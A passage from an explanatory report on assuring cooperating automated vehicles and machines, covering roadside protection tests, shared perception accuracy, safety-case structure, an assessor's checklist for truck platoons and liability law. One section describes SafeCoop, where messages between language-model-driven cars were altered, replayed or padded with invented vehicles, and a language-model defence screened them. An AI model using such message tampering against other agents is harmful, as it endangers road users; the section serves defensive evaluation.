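ARGUS made the cars much less likely to crash but nearly three times as likely to block one another, because each car gave way without regard to what the others were doing. Another test isolated the effect of this lack of coordination. With one driving system, there were 21 collisions without protection and 2 with *CoSafe*. When the roadside unit still watched the whole scene but chose each car's path separately, there were 82, so even with good information, uncoordinated corrections were worse than none.

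*CoSafe* also worked fairly well with poor radio communication. In its runs, collisions rose from 2 to 6 when the unit's messages arrived half a second late, and to 3 when 30 per cent of them were lost.

The 30 remaining collisions came from roughly 300 route runs, a rate far above what any integrity level allows. About one in six interventions was unnecessary, and the unit gave no warning before about 6 per cent of violations. The method also assumes that the cars' reports are true. Once the unit has matched a car it detects on the road to one reporting by radio, it uses the reported speed instead of its own estimate. None of the experiments included a false report.

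A larger gap is that *CoSafe* does not assure the roadside unit. A car that receives no path follows its own plan, so silence can mean either that the plan is safe or that the unit has failed. This does little harm if every car is safe enough without the unit, but a manufacturer that relied on the unit's protection would lose it without noticing. A regular signed message confirming that the unit is working would distinguish the two cases.

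A wrong path is more dangerous than no path, because the cars follow whatever they receive, and a single fault could misdirect several of them at once. Each car could first check the path with its own sensors, as in Mair and Althoff's protocol, where a vehicle accepts a command only if it could still brake in time afterwards. The unit also needs its own safety case, covering its sensors, map, software and maintenance, and ending in a guarantee with a bound and an integrity level. In the experiments, all the cars and the unit used the same pre-trained perception software, so the safety case would also have to address errors they share.

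### Six cars at a roundabout

*CoSafe* assumes a shared picture of the traffic. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, July 2026) measured how good such a picture is. The tests combined simulated cars with a vehicle-in-the-loop set-up, in which a real vehicle takes part in a simulated scene. Up to six connected cars at a roundabout shared their positions and the objects they detected.

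The method divides the area into small cells and calculates for each one the probability that something is in it. The researchers compared one car alone with groups of three and six, and added five levels of random error to the cars' own positions. These are the results at the lowest and highest levels:

| Typical position error | Cars | Area seen | Occupied cells found | Cells marked occupied that really were |
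|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 24% | 82% | 94% |
| 0 m | 3 | 64% | 92% | 83% |
| 0 m | 6 | 86% | 94% | 88% |
| 2 m | 1 | 24% | 72% | 74% |
| 2 m | 3 | 64% | 80% | 68% |
| 2 m | 6 | 86% | 81% | 70% |

Sharing more than tripled the area in view and revealed more of the obstacles. It also produced more false obstacles, and cars lost time braking for them. Position errors cancelled much of the benefit. With a typical error of 2 metres, six cars sharing data found about the same proportion of occupied cells as one car with no position error. A van that relies on a shared picture should therefore require a bound on each sender's position error as well as on its detections.

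The calculation treats the cars' observations as independent, an assumption that matters most when they all miss the same thing. Suppose a cell is as likely to be occupied as not, and each detector is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whether the cell is occupied or free. The probability that the cell is occupied falls to 10 per cent after one report of "free" and to 0.14 per cent after three. If the three cars run the same neural network and share a blind spot, the second and third reports add no information and the true probability is still about 10 per cent. The combined picture would then understate the probability that the cell is occupied by a factor of about 70.

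Antonopoulos and colleagues left out the radio network, and they left delays and the weighting of less trustworthy senders to future work. They describe checks for contradictory reports, such as a car that should be visible to another but isn't, but their results don't show how well those checks work. They tested only one roundabout, and they measured the accuracy of the picture but not whether a car that used it would drive safely.

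### Cars that cooperate in ordinary language

*SafeCoop*, from October 2025, tests cars that exchange sentences as well as numbers. A language model drives each of the four cars in a scenario and describes its surroundings and planned actions. The researchers interfered with the messages in 32 scenarios and added a defence. In the defence, other language models look for suspicious content and compare each message with the receiver's own view and with other messages. The driving score, out of 100, combines how much of the route a car completes with penalties for collisions and other violations.

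| Messages | Score without the defence | Score with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None (each car drives alone) | 34.7 | – |
| Honest | 55.9 | – |
| Some lost | 39.6 | Not tested |
| Delayed or repeated | 42.3 | 46.3 |
| Altered | 30.3 | 51.3 |
| Altered, with invented vehicles added | 35.1 | 52.6 |

Cars that acted on altered messages scored slightly worse than cars with no messages. Much of their low score came from unfinished routes, as they completed 43 per cent of the distance, against 72 per cent with unaltered messages. The defence recovered most of the loss when the content was false. It helped much less with delayed or repeated messages, which are hard to detect from their content because it was true when first sent. A time stamp and a clock would detect most of these without a language model.

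The test also gave the defence time that a real car would not have. The simulator paused until every model had answered, so the vehicles covered no distance during a check. With the model used in the main tests, one round of checks took about a second. In that time a truck at 80 km/h travels 22 metres, more than the gap in a close platoon. None of the six models tested met the researchers' own limit of 20 to 500 milliseconds. All six are from 2024 or 2025, so the detection rates are of little use for judging current models, but pausing the simulator would make any model look more effective than it would be on the road.

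A sentence such as "I'm about to slow down for a cyclist" can help another car plan ahead, but it contains no bound, validity time or integrity level for an assessor to check. Cars could use ordinary language for advice that improves traffic flow and a fixed vocabulary for guarantees.

### Recording a dependency in the safety case

Test results reach an assessor as part of a safety case. For each dependency, the relying system's case needs four entries, here filled in for the leader's speed:

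| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| The neighbour's claim | Reported speed at most 2 km/h too high, ASIL D, valid for 2 seconds, between 40 and 90 km/h |
| The evidence behind it | The leader's approved certificate, and a summary of the sensor's analysis and tests with version numbers |
| The argument for believing it now | The signature is valid, the message is fresh, the guarantee is on the approved list and the radar agrees |
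| The argument for safety without it | The follower can set a safe gap from its own radar, and tests with silent and false leaders confirm this |

The second and third entries are easy to confuse. A sensor with a perfect approval file may still have broken this morning, and a fresh signature doesn't show how well the sensor was built. The fourth entry is the most likely to be missing, because it covers a situation that the rest of the safety case tries to rule out.

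SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, splits the top claim of a safety case into two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. The guidance is written for conditions such as weather and road type and does not cover collaborating systems. But engineers can treat "the vehicle ahead gives a valid speed guarantee" as one more operating condition, like a dry road. The first three entries then belong to the argument for operation inside the context. When the guarantee lapses, the truck has left that context, and the fourth entry belongs to the argument for operation outside it.

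The argument for operation outside the context has three parts: the system must recognise that it is leaving, have a strategy that minimises the risk once it has left, and be safe during the change. For recognition, SACE requires engineers to consider whether the system could recognise the boundary too early, too late, by mistake or not at all. If the follower believes a false claim, it has failed to recognise a boundary. Hawkins and colleagues say perfect recognition is impossible, so they suggest working to a stricter limit than the real one. Their example is a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h but treats 12 km/h as its limit. Similarly, the follower rejects messages that appear older than 200 milliseconds, although it could tolerate 300.

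The strategy may include handing control to a person, but it can't rely on that person for the first few seconds. Hawkins and colleagues cite a figure of about 35 seconds for a driver to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. A truck at 80 km/h travels almost 780 metres in that time. The safety case therefore has to show that the truck can stay safe without human help until then.

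As with ConSerts, the two truck makers can keep their safety cases separate and link them only through the claim. The leader's maker can then change its design without reopening the follower's case, as long as the guarantee and its conditions stay the same.

*Holistic Assurance Case for System-of-Systems* (2022) gives guidance on such modular cases for aviation, building on UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products. The aircraft maker writes the main case, and the makers of components and modifications write subordinate cases that fit inside it. The paper says that engineers often deal with a hazard in one system by a measure in another but don't formally record the dependency, so somebody who later modifies the aircraft may remove the measure without realising its purpose. It proposes recording in the case which organisation is responsible for each such measure.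 Anyone who modifies a product then has to confirm that the conditions for those measures still hold.

The paper also recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to check whether the safety argument still holds. For the platoon, one indicator could be the number of confirmed speed reports more than 2 km/h too high. ISO 26262 sets a target for ASIL D of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. If 1,000 pairs of trucks each platoon for 2,000 hours a year, the target allows fewer than 0.02 such failures a year across the fleet. A single confirmed violation would therefore justify suspending the guarantee and investigating.

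Nesting works in aviation because the aircraft maker is at the top, but two trucks of different brands have no such company above them. The maker of the following truck is the best candidate to own the safety case for the gap between them, since Reich and colleagues make the follower responsible for the distance. Hazards of the platoon as a whole, such as a long line of trucks blocking a slip road, would still have no owner. The scheme that lets the brands platoon together would have to assign responsibility for those hazards.

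### An assessor's questions for the platoon

An assessor can work through questions about the dependency in order, since a bad answer to an early one makes the later ones pointless. The answers here are for the two trucks travelling at 80 km/h with a gap of 30.3 metres, which allows for the leader braking at 9.81 m/s² and reporting its speed up to 2 km/h too high.

1. *What does the follower rely on, and is the list complete?* It relies on the leader's speed, the radio link and synchronised clocks. The clocks are easy to overlook, because the certificate mentions only the message delay that the follower calculates with them. It doesn't rely on the leader to limit its braking.

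2. *Does each claim state everything it should?* Not yet. The published certificates give bounds and conditions but no integrity level or validity time, so the assessor should send them back.

3. *Who examined the evidence behind the claim?* This needs a body that has looked at the speed sensor itself. A V2X certificate shows only that the truck may send messages.

4. *Could one fault affect both the claim and the check on it?* The radar is independent of the leader, but the follower has to add its own speed to the radar reading to get the leader's. If both trucks have the same wheel sensor with the same software, one fault could distort both figures, so the assessor should ask for the suppliers' names.

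5. *Is the follower safe if the claim is false?* That depends on how it uses the radar. Suppose it calculates with the reported speed and raises an alarm only when the radar clearly disagrees. As in the earlier example, an error of up to 5 km/h could then go unnoticed. In the worst case the gap would be 1.8 metres too short, and the follower would hit the stationary leader at about 17 km/h. If the follower instead always calculates with the lower of the two speeds, a single false value can't shorten the gap. When the report is wrong, the radar is still within 1.5 km/h, and when the radar is wrong, the report is still within 2. The same 30.3 metres covers both cases.

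6. *Can it reach its fallback in time?* With the lower-speed rule it is already there. If the messages stop, the follower continues with its radar, for which 30.0 metres is enough.

7. *Did the tests cover the limits of the claim and its failures?* The assessor should also ask who supplied the simulated leader, and whether the tests included older software versions.

8. *What would make the approval out of date?* A change to the leader's guarantee would, and so would new radar software in the follower. Someone has to be responsible for noticing each of these.

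9. *Who bears the risk, and who accepted it?* Hawkins and colleagues point out that these are often different people. Here the truck makers decide, while drivers in nearby cars bear part of the risk. The case should record the basis for the decision.

The fifth and sixth answers make it harder for the makers to justify relying on the leader. With these numbers, the follower's radar is slightly more accurate than the leader's guarantee, so the claim doesn't shorten the gap. The claim is useful because neither source has to reach ASIL D alone, provided the makers can show that the two are independent. If they already have a radar that meets ASIL D, the assessor can reasonably ask why the follower relies on the leader's speed.

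The speed dependency could pass once the makers have filled the gaps under questions 2 and 3. The assessor should still refuse to approve the platoon, because the calculation assumes that the follower can brake at 6 m/s², and the ENSEMBLE project found no reliable way to estimate how hard it can brake. If the true figure is 5 m/s², the follower needs another 8.6 metres, several times more than any plausible error in the leader's speed would require.

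### Who answers for a false claim

If a false claim does lead to a crash, responsibility depends on why it was false and on what the relying system did with it. From an engineering point of view, it could fall as follows:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The speed sensor never met its stated bound | The leader's manufacturer, as provider |
| The leader's owner ignored a fault warning | The operator of the leading truck |
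| An assessor approved the guarantee without examining the evidence | The certifier, together with the manufacturer |
| An adapter between the two systems converted the units wrongly | The integrator that supplied it |
| The follower used the claim after it had expired | The follower's manufacturer |
| The follower's operator had switched off the radar check | The relying operator |

The provider is responsible for the truth of its claim, and the relying system's maker is responsible for the decision to rely on it. A follower's maker is therefore partly to blame for relying on a false report from the leader if a competent designer would have checked the report against radar. To separate the causes, investigators need records from both trucks showing which signed claim arrived and when, what the radar measured, and what the follower did.

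The law is less specific. In the European Union, the robot arm and its laser scanner will come under the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces the present directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026; Northern Ireland Assembly document). Point 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to design a machine so that connecting another device to it, directly or remotely, doesn't lead to a hazardous situation.

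CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) requested more time in January to meet this rule. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, manufacturers want the rule to apply from 11 December 2027, together with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, partly because the technical standard for the rule was late. In the autumn, *Webinar*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, still listed cybersecurity among the requirements for January 2027, so manufacturers should plan for that date.

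The requirements for AI in machines will take longer. EUROGIP says an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical rules for high-risk AI from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, through a further act due by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

Point 1.1.9 places the duty on the maker of the machine that receives the connection. It doesn't specify how much evidence about the other device is enough, or how two makers should divide the blame. An integrator can also take on more responsibility than it expects. Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation* explains that anyone who affects a machine's compliance by modifying it in a way its maker didn't foresee counts as the manufacturer and must reassess it. A factory might be in that position if it connects an arm to a scanner that the arm's maker never considered. A ConSert that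 describes acceptable partners in advance could help show that the maker foresaw the connection.

The United Nations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems in road vehicles on 24 June 2026. Goods vehicles are among the vehicles covered by UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. A new UN regulation normally takes effect about six months after the UN notifies its members, so No. 185 would take effect in early 2027.

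Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate the safety of their systems through a safety case and an audited safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March that the drafts relied more on these and on in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The safety case is therefore an obvious place for an argument about a neighbouring system's claim. But authorities approve one type of vehicle at a time, so two trucks of different brands would be approved separately, not as a pair. A roadside unit like the one in *CoSafe* is not a vehicle, so these approvals would not cover it.

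National law decides who pays for an accident. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an approved company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answerable for how a vehicle drives itself. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle that causes an accident compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable. If the follower crashed because of a false speed report, its insurer would pay and could then seek the money from the leader's manufacturer. Neither Act has a special rule for vehicles that rely on each other's data, so the ordinary law of negligence and product liability would determine how much each party owes.

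Companies that work together regularly can settle these questions by contract, including who keeps the records and who may suspend a doubtful guarantee. Makers of trucks that meet by chance on a motorway have no such contract, so the body that approves the guarantees would have to set the terms as a condition of joining, much as AEF already requires manufacturers to accept sole responsibility for the safety of their products.
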